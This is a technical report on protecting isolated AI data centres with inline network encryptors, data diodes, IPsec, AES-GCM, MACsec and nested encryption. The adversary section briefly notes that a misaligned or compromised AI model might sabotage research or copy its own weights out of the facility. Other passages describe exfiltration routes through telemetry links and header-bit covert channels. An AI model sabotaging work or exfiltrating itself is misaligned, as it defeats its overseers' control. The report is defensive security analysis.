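# Network Encryptors and One-Way Data Diodes for Secure AI Facilities

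## Why an isolated AI facility still needs connections

An inline network encryptor is a dedicated device that encrypts everything leaving a site over a network line and decrypts what arrives from its partner device at the other end. A data diode is a network device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Governments and operators of industrial plants have long used both. Recent proposals for protecting the most capable AI systems also include them, because a developer that disconnects its computers from the internet usually still has to move data between its own buildings, and may want people outside to know whether the machines are running properly.

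### What the developer protects

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Producing them takes a great deal of computing power, large datasets and unpublished methods. The US research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without that expense. They still have to pay to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and need some knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, pointed out that whoever holds the weights can also remove the developer's safety training.

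Model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorise that much or pass it on in conversation. The weights' size also makes exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a facility, harder to hide.

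Algorithms have no such natural protection, because some of the most valuable ideas are very short. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could give away a valuable idea, and Thiergart spoke of secrets that fill a couple of lines of code. A stolen idea is worth less than stolen weights to a thief without computers, data and engineers, but a well-equipped rival can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. A bandwidth limit that makes terabytes take weeks to transfer lets a paragraph of text through at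 once, and network equipment cannot stop a researcher from revealing an idea in conversation.

Sources differ on whether to count training data among the assets to protect. RAND left it out of the 2024 study, partly because developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and so never had exclusive control of it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), lists training data as an asset alongside weights and algorithms, and includes sabotage and poisoning of training runs among the threats. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a security standard for AI developers, has the widest list. It adds a model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

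To poison a system, an attacker only has to get something into the facility. Thiergart expects this danger to grow as developers hand more of their research to AI systems, since a rival that has already caught up gains little from theft but might gain a lot from delaying the other side by a few weeks. She also warned of covert sabotage that gradually lowers performance and wastes resources before anyone notices. How much a few weeks would matter is guesswork, as she said. Still, the possibility of sabotage is reason enough to check which way data can flow through any connection, as well as how much.

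Security engineers sort these concerns into three categories, and the draft standard adopts all of them. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and availability means that it is there when its owners need it. Encryptors and diodes mainly protect confidentiality and integrity. They add little to availability, and each is another device on the line that can fail.

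### The adversary

The term Security Level 5 (SL5) also comes from RAND's 2024 study. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level for each.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 |
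| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders with fewer resources but better access | 10 | several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and comparable groups | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

Each budget is for a single operation. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the top class of attacker almost unchanged: about 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, who work for years with up to $1 billion and can use state infrastructure and access that their agencies built up over decades. Such an opponent can tap a long-distance cable, recruit an employee, tamper with a device before the customer receives it, and keep a stock of software flaws unknown to manufacturers. Thiergart and colleagues also count the AI models themselves as possible insiders, since a misaligned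 or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. The first version of their draft has no measures specifically for that case, but they expect the defences against states to cover much of it.

RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one "that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of these states. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about what that would take. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an attacker of the top class. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

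Since then, the SL5 Task Force, a group of AI developers' security staff, former officials and engineers, has tried to change that. It began work in March 2025 and wrote the 2026 draft standard, aiming to make SL5 achievable for leading developers by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, who co-leads the group, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. This was her personal impression, and she said that no public figures existed. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), also puts current best practice below SL5. However, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) says that developers could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology, provided that the facilities only run finished models and accept fixed software and limited connectivity.

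### Air gaps, and red and black

An air gap is the absence of any connection between a system and outside networks. Data crosses it only when somebody carries it over on a disk or memory stick. This is a large security gain because an attacker on the internet has no network path in, but staff have to bring in every software update by hand, and the disks and memory sticks can carry malware. The Stuxnet worm reached computers at an Iranian nuclear site on a memory stick.

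The SL5 draft uses the term "air-gapped" more loosely. Its protected network is air-gapped from external networks but can include several distant facilities, including remote offices, joined by encrypted links. The gap therefore surrounds a whole network instead of a building. Data may travel between sites through hundreds of kilometres of cable that the developer cannot guard, so isolation over that stretch depends on encryption. Someone who splices the cable has physical access to the signal, so the encryptors must make it useless to them.

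An encryptor has a red side, which carries readable data and connects to the site's own computers, and a black side, which carries only encrypted data and connects to the long-distance line. The draft standard also uses these colors for physical areas. A "Red Zone" is a hardened space where protected information may be present, and a "Black Zone" has no network path to such information, so an encryptor's black port may well be inside a Red Zone.

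### Why a firewall is not enough

Most organisations control their network boundary with a firewall. This is a computer whose software reads the header of each packet of data, compares the sender, destination and type of traffic with a list of rules, then forwards the packet or drops it. An administrator could write a rule that lets log files out and nothing in. In practice, the rule would have to let some traffic in, because most network programs rely on the receiver to send back confirmation of what it has received.

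Even a perfect rule is stored in the firewall's memory, where the administrator, or anyone who steals the administrator's password, can change it in seconds. A flaw in the firewall's software may also let an attacker bypass the rule or take over the machine. Such flaws turn up even in code that many experts examine. RAND counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years in OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic, and the adversary described in the SL5 draft would probably know of others before the public did.

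A data diode enforces its one-way rule in hardware. A typical diode has a light source on the sending side, a light detector on the receiving side, and nothing that could shine light back. An attacker who controlled every computer at both ends still couldn't send data inward through it, because no command can make a detector emit a signal. Breaking the rule requires a physical change to the device, either on site or before delivery. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, accordingly rates hardware-enforced separation as stronger than separation by software. RAND went further in 2024, calling for critical assumptions to be built into hardware from SL4 upward, where it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points.

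Hardware rules are crude, however. A diode fixes the direction in which data travels, but it cannot distinguish a temperature reading from part of the model weights. The argument for hardware also applies only partly to encryptors. An encryptor is a dedicated device, but its protection depends on a cipher, secret keys and the internal software that handles them, and any of these can have faults.

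### Two needs for a connection

One need is to carry traffic between sites with the same owner. A developer may want to train one model on computers in two places, or to let researchers in a city work on machines in a remote data centre. The SL5 draft gives San Francisco as an example of an office location inside the protected network, and Thiergart said in her talk that it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert, next to the data centres. This traffic is heavy and runs in both directions. The owner trusts both ends equally, but the line between them is exposed. Inline network encryptors make everything on that line unreadable to outsiders.

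The other need is to send telemetry (logs, alarms and measurements) to the people who monitor the facility. Some of them may work elsewhere, such as a security team that watches several sites or a contractor who looks after the cooling. Their own network may well be connected to the internet, and they don't need access to the weights. A data diode lets telemetry out and blocks any traffic back in. Ordinary programs rely on two-way traffic, so operators usually buy a diode together with software for each side, a combination called a unidirectional gateway.

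Stolen data could also leave through a telemetry line. IAPS lists management networks, which administrators use to control and monitor machines, as one possible route for stolen weights, along with the main network and covert channels.

Both needs conflict with the way the industry builds AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones, modelled on scientific supercomputers. In a supercomputer, the access zone handles connections to outside networks, and a management zone handles configuration, auditing and monitoring. AI data centres have more outside connections because their storage systems often fetch training data from external sources and may share models and other data with external parties. A developer that wants isolation has to remove most of these connections before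 deciding how to protect the few that remain.

An isolated AI facility might remove all its connections. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) started with a generic AI data centre and removed every step and feature they judged unnecessary. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, few people on site and a service that runs intermittently and tolerates delay. It is the best evidence that connections are optional. The design would suit a facility that runs a finished model for users who can wait much better than a laboratory whose researchers change their code every day. RAND's August 2026 design for running finished models also has fixed software, but it keeps some connections and controls them with data diodes.

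The SL5 draft's boundary rule prohibits connections to external networks and states no exception for one-way connections, so it allows less telemetry than encryptors or diodes could support. Read strictly, the rule would require a developer's monitoring staff to work inside the protected network. Sending telemetry through a diode to an outside monitoring centre would require either a change to the standard or a looser reading of it.

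### A worked example

A single imaginary developer makes the quantities easier to compare. All the values in the table are assumptions, and they describe no real facility.

| Item | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Sites | A and B, 800 km apart, with the same owner |
| Link between A and B | 400 Gbit/s |
| Model | 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) at one byte each, so 2 TB |
| Telemetry | 10 Mbit/s from site A to an outside monitoring centre |

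The model's two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, which the link between the sites could carry in 40 seconds at its full rate. The telemetry stream is 40,000 times slower. If an attacker filled it entirely with weights, copying the model would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. Distance also matters when two sites work on one model. Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 km a second, so a message from A takes at least 4 milliseconds to reach B, and the reply takes at least as long.

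## How an inline network encryptor works

An inline network encryptor encrypts traffic on the line, so the computers on its red side send ordinary packets and need no special software. In *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol*, Kent and Seo (2005) call this arrangement a "bump-in-the-wire" and note that it is common in military systems.

Most everyday encryption does not use an inline encryptor. A web browser and a web server encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), which each program has to support for itself. If someone sets up a backup program and forgets to switch TLS on, the backup leaves the building in readable form. A software VPN (virtual private network) covers all of a computer's traffic and often follows the same standards as an inline encryptor. But it runs on a general-purpose machine and shares memory with other programs, so a flaw in one of them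 may expose its keys. Some AI processors can also encrypt data that passes between chips. This helps against someone who probes a circuit board, but the data is decrypted before it leaves the building.

An inline encryptor encrypts all traffic on the line, whichever program sent it. But traffic stays readable on the red side, so someone who breaks into the site's own network can read it before it reaches the encryptor. Developers can also use TLS inside the site to protect this traffic.

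Many network switches can encrypt traffic, but a separate device may be more secure. Senetas' *MACsec for WAN and High-Assurance Encryptors* contrasts single-purpose devices with network equipment that encrypts as one job among many. A device with fewer functions needs less software, and so has fewer places for a flaw. Senetas makes encryptors and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A dedicated device can still be insecure. Kent and Seo warn that a faulty operating system, poor random numbers or sloppy management can undo the protection that their standard describes.

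### From the ARPANET to HAIPE

Cipher machines for fixed lines could scramble everything, because only one machine sat at the other end. Packet networks are harder to protect because many users share the lines and the switches have to read each packet's destination to forward it. An encryptor that scrambled the destination would make the packet undeliverable. Engineers first dealt with this problem on the ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet.

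The technology company BBN built the first packet encryptor, the Private Line Interface, for the US defence research agency ARPA. From 1975 the National Security Agency (NSA) approved it for limited use with classified data. Each unit contained a government cipher machine, and staff had to load its keys by hand. Between 1975 and 1980 BBN and Collins Radio built a prototype, Black-Crypto-Red, that fetched keys automatically from a central server and let header information bypass the encryption. A later NSA system, Blacker, reached users in the late 1980s.

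The US Naval Research Laboratory and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, developed IPsec in the 1990s. IPsec is a public set of standards for encrypting packets that follow the Internet Protocol (IP), the addressing system of the internet and most private networks. Kent and Seo, both at BBN, wrote the 2005 version of its architecture.

The NSA based its specification for government encryptors on IPsec. A device that meets the specification is called a High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor, or HAIPE. The specification adds restrictions and some features, such as sending the same encrypted data to many sites at once, and covers both secret and published ciphers. Many HAIPE devices need staff to program their routes in advance and cannot adjust when the network's layout changes. The published IPsec standards describe fairly well what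 happens to a packet inside a HAIPE device.

### One packet from site A to site B

Suppose a computer at site A sends a 1,500-byte packet to a computer at site B. The packet's header contains both computers' internal addresses. When the packet arrives at the red port of site A's encryptor, the device compares the header with an ordered list of rules called the Security Policy Database. In Kent and Seo's design, the device encrypts the packet, drops it, or lets it through unencrypted, depending on the matching rule. If no rule matches, the device drops the packet.

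Letting packets through unencrypted is dangerous here because one careless rule would put readable data on the black line. The encryptors need this exception for the messages they use to agree on keys, since they have no keys for that traffic yet, but a strict operator would allow no other exceptions.

If the rule calls for encryption, it points to a security association, which is a record of the keys, cipher, packet counter and partner device for one direction of traffic. A two-way link therefore needs two. The encryptor then follows the steps in Kent (2005), *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*. It adds one to the packet counter, pads the packet to a suitable length and encrypts all of it, including the original header. It also computes an authentication tag, a short check value that nobody can produce without the key. Then it adds a new header in front, addressed from A's encryptor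 to B's.

| Part of the new packet | Bytes | Readable on the black side | Altering it makes B drop the packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer IP header | 20 | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Index of the security association, and packet counter | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Initialisation vector (a number that never repeats under one key) | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Original packet with its header | 1,500 | No | Yes |
| Padding and trailer | 4 | No | Yes |
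| Authentication tag | 16 | Yes | Yes |

The packet is now 1,556 bytes long. Routers on the black network use its outer header to forward it. Someone who taps the line can see that one encryptor sent 1,556 bytes to another, but cannot see which computers were communicating or what they sent.

At site B, the encryptor uses the index to find the right security association, and drops the packet if there is none. It checks the counter for repeats, verifies the tag and decrypts the contents. It then compares the original header with the rules for that association, so that a partner allowed to reach one group of computers cannot use its keys to reach another. The 1,500-byte packet leaves by the red port, unchanged except for small details such as a lower hop count. The encryptor logs every packet that fails a check.

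The outer header can leak data if the operator sets the device up carelessly. Networks use a six-bit field in each header to mark urgent traffic. In the basic design, the encryptor copies this field to the outer header so routers on the black network can give urgent packets priority. A compromised computer at site A could set these bits to send data to someone tapping the line. The 400 Gbit/s link in the worked example carries about 31 million full-size packets a second, so six bits per packet add up to 188 Mbit/s, enough to copy the 2 TB model in about a day. Kent and Seo describe this as a covert channel, and their standard lets administrators fix the field at a constant value. A developer protecting model weights should do this, even though the black network will then treat all its packets alike.

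### How AES-GCM encrypts and checks a packet

Inline encryptors usually use AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), a cipher that encrypts one 16-byte block at a time under a secret key. Packets are much longer than 16 bytes, so the device also needs a method for applying AES to a whole packet. *The Use of Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) in IPsec Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Viega and McGrew, 2005) specifies one that encrypts a packet and computes its tag together, which is called authenticated encryption.

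The encryptor begins with a nonce, a 12-byte number that it uses for only one packet under a given key. It joins the nonce to the numbers 2, 3, 4 and so on, and runs each combination through AES. The results form a keystream, which looks like random noise to anyone without the key. The encryptor combines the keystream with the packet using XOR, an operation (written ⊕) that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If E stands for AES under the secret key, N for the nonce, P for a block of the packet and C for its encrypted form, then

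Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E(N, i + 1)

B's encryptor generates the same keystream and applies XOR again, which restores the original. No keystream block depends on any other, so hardware can compute many at once. At 400 Gbit/s, the encryptor has to produce about 3.1 billion blocks a second. If each circuit finished one block per cycle at a billion cycles a second, the encryptor would need four circuits running in parallel.

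This step alone does nothing to stop tampering. If an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted data, the same bit flips in the decrypted packet, and nobody needs the key to do it. On a link that carries weights or training data, that would be a way to sabotage a model without being able to read it. The tag closes this gap. The encryptor runs a block of zeros through AES to get a secret number H, the hash key. It then treats the encrypted blocks and the readable index and counter (together with their lengths) as the coefficients X₁ to Xₘ of a polynomial, and evaluates the polynomial at H:

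T = E(N, 1) ⊕ (X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H)

The multiplication takes place in a finite field, a number system with 2¹²⁸ elements that suits binary hardware. If an attacker changes any block, the polynomial almost certainly gives a different value, so the tag no longer matches and B's encryptor drops the packet.

Viega and McGrew point to a proof that breaking GCM within its intended limits would mean breaking the underlying cipher. One of those limits is the amount of data encrypted under a single key, since security declines slightly with each message. Their standard requires a new key before 2⁶⁴ blocks, which the 400 Gbit/s link would take 187 years to reach, and operators replace keys far sooner. After one day at the full rate, if AES is sound, an attacker's advantage in distinguishing the keystream from random noise is at most about one in nine billion.

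### Why a nonce must never repeat

If the encryptor uses the same nonce twice under one key, it generates the same keystream twice. An eavesdropper can then combine the two encrypted packets by XOR, and the keystream cancels out:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

*Ghost-in-the-Wireless* (2014), a study of attacks on low-power wireless sensors, explains that an eavesdropper who can guess the contents of one message can read the other without the key. Network traffic is full of guessable content, such as standard headers and long runs of zeros.

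Nonce reuse does more lasting damage to the tags. Two tags with the same nonce share the term E(N, 1), which also cancels, leaving an equation in which H is the only unknown. The cryptographer Antoine Joux pointed this out, as *A Note on the Influence of a Zero Length Nonce on GCM* (2026) recounts. With H, an attacker can forge packets that pass the check. The note adds that if a system accepts an empty nonce, a single encrypted message is enough to recover H. The international ISO/IEC version of GCM permits empty nonces, while NIST's version requires at least one bit. IPsec fixes the nonce length at 12 bytes, so the empty-nonce attack doesn't apply to it.

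NIST warned from the start that nobody should deploy GCM without ensuring that nonces are unique, as Route Fifty's *Guidelines for cryptographic authentication ready for review* (2007) reported. Böck, Zauner and colleagues (2016), in *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, still found 184 web servers that repeated nonces when they scanned the internet, including some at large corporations and financial institutions. These were TLS servers, and a specialist manufacturer of network encryptors may well be more careful, but its devices use the same cipher and also need unique nonces.

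A counter is the simplest way to avoid reusing a nonce. In IPsec, the nonce consists of four bytes that stay fixed for the life of a security association and an eight-byte initialisation vector, which is usually a counter. The scheme fails if a device restarts and counts from one again with the same key. Viega and McGrew therefore prohibit fixed, manually configured keys with GCM and require a system that supplies fresh keys automatically.

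NIST is revising its GCM standard and has decided to withdraw support for tags shorter than 96 bits, because short tags are easier to forge. IPsec still allows 64-bit tags alongside the full 128-bit ones. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (2026) also proposes a wider variant, wGCM, which works on 256-bit blocks. Larger blocks let one key safely protect more data.

### Replayed packets

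An attacker who can neither read nor alter a packet can still record it and send it again. The copy has the valid tag that A's encryptor produced, so without a further check, a computer at B might carry out the same command twice.

The packet counter prevents this. B's encryptor records the highest number it has verified and which numbers in a window of recent ones it has already received. It drops duplicates and any packet whose number is below the window. Only a packet with a valid tag can move the window forward. Otherwise, an attacker could send a fake packet with a huge number and make the encryptor reject all the genuine ones.

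The window exists because packets sometimes arrive out of order. Kent's standard sets a minimum of 32 packets and a preferred default of 64. It recommends larger windows for faster links but gives no figures for links of several gigabits a second. At 400 Gbit/s, 64 full-size packets go by in about 2 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 400 metres through fibre. If the black network spread the traffic over two cables, one a kilometre longer than the other, B's encryptor would discard good packets that took the longer route. At this speed, either the window has to cover thousands of packets or all the traffic has to take one path.

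### How two devices agree on keys

IPsec devices usually obtain their encryption keys through the Internet Key Exchange (IKE) protocol. Before installation, the operator gives each encryptor a private signing key, a certificate that confirms the matching public key, and a list of permitted partners. The devices can then authenticate each other and agree on encryption keys over the black line.

Each picks a large random number, which it keeps secret. Call them a and b. Starting from a public number g, A's encryptor sends gᵃ and B's sends gᵇ, with the arithmetic done in a system where nobody can feasibly work back from gᵃ to a. Both can now compute gᵃᵇ, while an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot. (A large quantum computer could, so designers are moving to quantum-resistant replacements.)

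So far, neither device has verified who is at the other end. Someone in the middle of the line could run one exchange with A and another with B, then pass the traffic along and read it all. Each encryptor therefore signs the details of the exchange with its private key, and the other verifies the signature and checks that the signer is on its list. The basic negotiation takes four messages, or two round trips, which take at least 16 milliseconds between sites 800 km apart.

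The encryptors then derive the traffic keys from the shared secret. With AES-256, they need 36 bytes for each direction, 32 for the key and four for the fixed part of the nonce. Each direction has its own key because both devices number their packets from one. If they shared a key and the fixed part of the nonce, they would use the same nonces from the first packet on.

To replace the keys, the encryptors set up a new pair of security associations while the old pair still works. Each packet carries the index of its association, so the receiver can decrypt both old and new packets until the old ones stop arriving, and the link never pauses. If the devices pick new random numbers each time and erase the old ones, a thief who later steals a signing key still can't decrypt traffic recorded earlier. This property, called forward secrecy, is useful against states that can tap a cable and store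 the traffic for years.

With preplaced keys, staff avoid the negotiation by loading the same secret key into every device before it carries traffic. HAIPE devices can use preplaced keys to send one encrypted stream to a whole group of sites, which would be awkward if every pair had to negotiate separately. Because the devices exchange no key-agreement messages, the black side doesn't need the complicated software that handles them. The keys also don't depend on math problems that a quantum computer could solve.

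The disadvantages of preplaced keys are mostly practical. An attacker who captures one device and extracts its key can read everything the group sent under that key, including traffic recorded before the theft. Somebody has to carry new keys to each site. Receivers can tell that a packet came from a member of the group, but generally not which one. Kent's standard advises against offering replay protection with manually distributed keys, and requires anyone who does so to preserve the counter through every reboot. For two AI sites with one owner, negotiated keys are the better default.

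### Encryption at the optical, Ethernet and IP levels

IPsec is the most portable choice because its output can cross any network that carries IP packets, including the public internet. An observer can still see the addresses of the two encryptors in the outer header, and the size and timing of every packet. Speed can be a problem. Viega and McGrew wrote their 2005 standard with 10 and 40 Gbit/s equipment in mind, and one of the faster HAIPE models, L3Harris's KG-245X, runs at 10 Gbit/s. A developer would need 40 of these in parallel to fill the example's 400 Gbit/s link.

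MACsec works one level further down, protecting Ethernet frames, the units in which computers and switches on a local network pass data to each other. *MACsec Encryption for the wired LAN* shows that the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving network adapters stay readable, as does a short security tag. Everything after that is unreadable, including the IP header, so an eavesdropper doesn't learn IP addresses. Nokia's *MACsec 802.1AE header* lists the contents of the security tag, chiefly a packet number that supplies part of the nonce and guards against replays.

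MACsec was designed for local networks, and in its basic form it protects one hop at a time. macaddress-net's *What is MACsec?* lists as a limitation that each switch along the way decrypts the frame. This may be acceptable inside a developer's own building, but not in a telephone company's exchange. One remedy is to lease a direct optical path, with no switch between the two encryptors. Another is to use Ethernet Data Encryption devices, which keep frames encrypted across a carrier's Ethernet network while leaving readable what the carrier needs to direct them. According to the *802.1AE* page of IEEE, the engineering association that maintains the MACsec standard, a 2017 amendment specified these devices. In February 2026 an IEEE contributor proposed carrying MACsec across the label-switched networks that many carriers run, which would remove much of the remaining difference between MACsec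 and IPsec.

Optical encryption happens in the equipment that turns data into light for the long-distance fibre. This equipment sends a continuous stream of fixed-size frames whether or not the computers have anything to send, so the encrypted signal looks the same during a training run as when the computers are idle. Kent notes that IPsec could imitate this by sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate, but considers this unlikely to be practical in many settings because the filler would use up shared bandwidth. The drawback of optical encryption is that it needs an unbroken optical path between the sites, though the path can include amplifiers because they boost the light without decoding it. Manufacturers offer optical encryption at the full data rate of a single wavelength, which can be hundreds of gigabits a second.

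| | Optical | MACsec | IPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible on the line | A constant stream | Adapter addresses; size and timing of frames | Encryptors' IP addresses; size and timing of packets |
| Can cross | A dedicated fibre or wavelength | A direct link, or a carrier's Ethernet with suitable devices | Any IP network |
| Delay in hardware | Small beside that of the fibre | Nanoseconds | About a microsecond or more at 10 Gbit/s |
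| Speed | The full rate of a wavelength | Up to 400 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s (KG-245X) |

The MACsec figures come from macaddress-net, which gives no measurements, but arithmetic supports them. A receiver that verifies packets before forwarding them must hold each one until it has checked the tag, which arrives last. Receiving 1,500 bytes takes 30 nanoseconds at 400 Gbit/s and 1.2 microseconds at 10 Gbit/s, and real devices add some processing time. At either speed, the delay is tiny compared with the 4 milliseconds light takes to travel from site A to site B, so delay is a poor reason to leave a long link unencrypted.

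For the example's 400 Gbit/s link, MACsec or optical encryption over a leased wavelength is the natural choice. IPsec is a good option when the traffic must cross another party's routers, or when the link is slow enough for a government IP encryptor. Operators can also encrypt at two levels by placing one encryptor behind another.

### What the added bytes cost

Encryption makes every packet longer, and the extra bytes use some of the link's capacity. By Viega and McGrew's figures, IPsec adds 34 to 37 bytes with a full-length tag, depending on the padding. For all the packet sizes in the table, it adds 36 bytes, and the outer header adds another 20, for a total of 56. MACsec adds about 32 bytes, 16 for the security tag with the sender's identifier and 16 for the authentication tag.

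| Original packet | Share of bandwidth lost to IPsec | Share lost to MACsec |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| 1,500 bytes | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| 9,000 bytes | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The share is the number of added bytes divided by the new total, so for a 64-byte packet under IPsec it is 56 ÷ 120. The calculation excludes the framing that Ethernet puts around every packet, encrypted or not. On a simple link between two devices, MACsec can omit the sender's identifier, which saves eight bytes. IPsec over IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, has a 40-byte outer header and therefore adds 20 more bytes.

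A developer that moves weights between sites can use large packets, so that encryption barely slows the transfer. Sending the 2 TB model takes 40 seconds without encryption. With IPsec it takes 40.2 seconds in 9,000-byte packets, 41.5 seconds in 1,500-byte packets and 75 seconds in 64-byte packets. The overhead on small packets affects traffic such as acknowledgements and remote typing, which seldom fills a link.

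The added length can also make packets too large for the network. Many networks accept IP packets of at most 1,500 bytes, and IPsec lengthens a full-size packet to 1,556. The encryptor or a router then has to split it in two, and the other side has to reassemble it. Kent warns that this significantly reduces performance and gives attackers a way to overload the receiver. Operators avoid it by setting the computers on the red side to send slightly smaller packets, or by ordering a line that accepts larger ones.

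### When the packet counter runs out

The original MACsec standard gives each frame a 32-bit packet number. IEEE notes describe the nonce as this number together with a 64-bit identifier for the sender. Reusing a packet number under the same key would repeat a nonce, so the devices need a new key before the counter runs through its roughly 4.3 billion values.

MACsec devices get their shared key through the MACsec Key Agreement protocol. According to IEEE's *802.1AE-2006* page, the protocol finds devices that have authenticated each other and elects one of them as key server, which generates a key and distributes it to the others. In IKE, by contrast, both devices contribute to the secret. The MACsec key server also monitors packet numbers so that it can issue a new key before they run out, according to another IEEE note. If an operator sets up the MACsec link with a fixed long-term key,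 someone who records the traffic and later steals that key can recover the keys distributed under it.

How much time the key server has depends on the speed of the link and the size of the frames. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes. MACsec adds 32, and Ethernet itself leaves the equivalent of 20 bytes before the next frame, for a total of 116 bytes, or 928 bits. A 400 Gbit/s link can therefore carry 431 million of these frames a second, and the counter runs out after

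2³² ÷ 431 million per second ≈ 10 seconds

With 1,500-byte packets, the counter lasts a little over two minutes, and with 9,000-byte packets, about 13. An IEEE working note on longer counters gave the worst case as just over 2 seconds, which is too low, because even 64-byte frames with nothing added and no gaps between them would take 5.5 seconds to use up the counter. The note's main concern is still valid, because updating a device's software can suspend key agreement for about a minute while traffic continues, and a 10-second counter would run out during that time.

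A correctly built device stops sending when its counter is full. Josh C (2018) saw this happen on an ordinary MACsec link, which stopped working after about 5 TB, or four billion packets. A reply on the mailing list explained that he had configured the link without the program that monitors the counter and replaces the key. Stopping is the right way to fail because it keeps the data secret, even though it interrupts the link. At 400 Gbit/s, however, the same 5 TB would pass in 100 seconds.

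IEEE's *802.1AEbw-2013*, an amendment to the standard, extended the packet number to 64 bits for links of 100 Gbit/s and above. According to Intel's guide to its MACsec hardware design, the sender transmits only the lower 32 bits and the receiver works out the upper half from the frames it has already accepted, so the longer number takes up no extra room in the frame. Even with the smallest frames at 400 Gbit/s, a 64-bit counter would take about 1,350 years to run out. The amendment made the longer counter optional, so a developer buying encryptors for a link this fast has to check that both ends support it.

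## Why two different encryptors are placed in series

An encryptor's cipher, nonces and counters protect a link only if the manufacturer implemented them correctly. A mistake in the random number generator or the key-agreement software can defeat all of these protections, and the operator may never notice. In nested encryption, the operator guards against such mistakes by encrypting traffic twice, with two independent encryptors in series, so that the traffic stays unreadable if one of them fails.

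### NSA's design for joining classified sites

The best-documented design comes from Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), an NSA scheme that lets US agencies protect classified data with layered commercial products. According to NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, agencies must consider CSfC first. NSA specifies the architecture and settings in documents called capability packages, and the customer picks products from an approved list. The Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package (version 1.2.0, March 2023) covers links between distant sites.

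Each site has an inner encryptor, next to its own computers, and an outer encryptor, next to the long-distance line. These encryptors divide the route into three kinds of network.

| Network | Position | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Between a site's computers and its inner encryptor | Readable data |
| Gray | Between the inner and outer encryptors | Data encrypted once |
| Black | Between the two sites' outer encryptors | Data encrypted twice |

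A packet from site A first reaches the inner encryptor, which encrypts it for its partner at site B. The outer encryptor treats the result like any other packet and encrypts it again, with different keys, for the outer encryptor at B. Site B removes the two layers in reverse order. Neither outer encryptor has the inner keys, so someone who takes over an outer device finds only encrypted data there.

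Monitoring the gray network can also reveal problems with the outer encryptors. The network should carry only the inner encryptors' traffic and the messages that administrators use to run the outer devices, so any other traffic suggests that an outer encryptor has failed or is misconfigured. NSA's *Capability Packages* includes a separate annex on collecting and analysing such monitoring data.

Administrators manage the outer encryptors from the gray network and the inner ones from the red network. Each layer also has its own certificate authority, which issues the certificates that encryptors use to recognise each other. If one authority served both layers, an attacker who took it over could issue false certificates for both. The NSA tightened the separation between inner and outer certificates in a 2022 annex on keys.

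One gray network can serve several red networks of different security levels, each with its own inner encryptors. NSA notes that the red networks can then share physical equipment without being able to communicate with one another. An AI developer could set up its research and office networks this way.

Each of the two tunnels can use either IPsec or MACsec, which gives four combinations. The number of bytes each combination adds can be calculated from the figures for single encryption, which are 56 for IPsec and 32 for MACsec.

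| Inner tunnel | Outer tunnel | What the black line has to be | Bytes added | Bandwidth lost with 1,500-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | IPsec | Any IP network | 112 | 6.9% |
| IPsec | MACsec | A direct link, or a carrier's Ethernet with suitable devices | 88 | 5.5% |
| MACsec | MACsec | A direct link, or a carrier's Ethernet with suitable devices | 64 | 4.1% |
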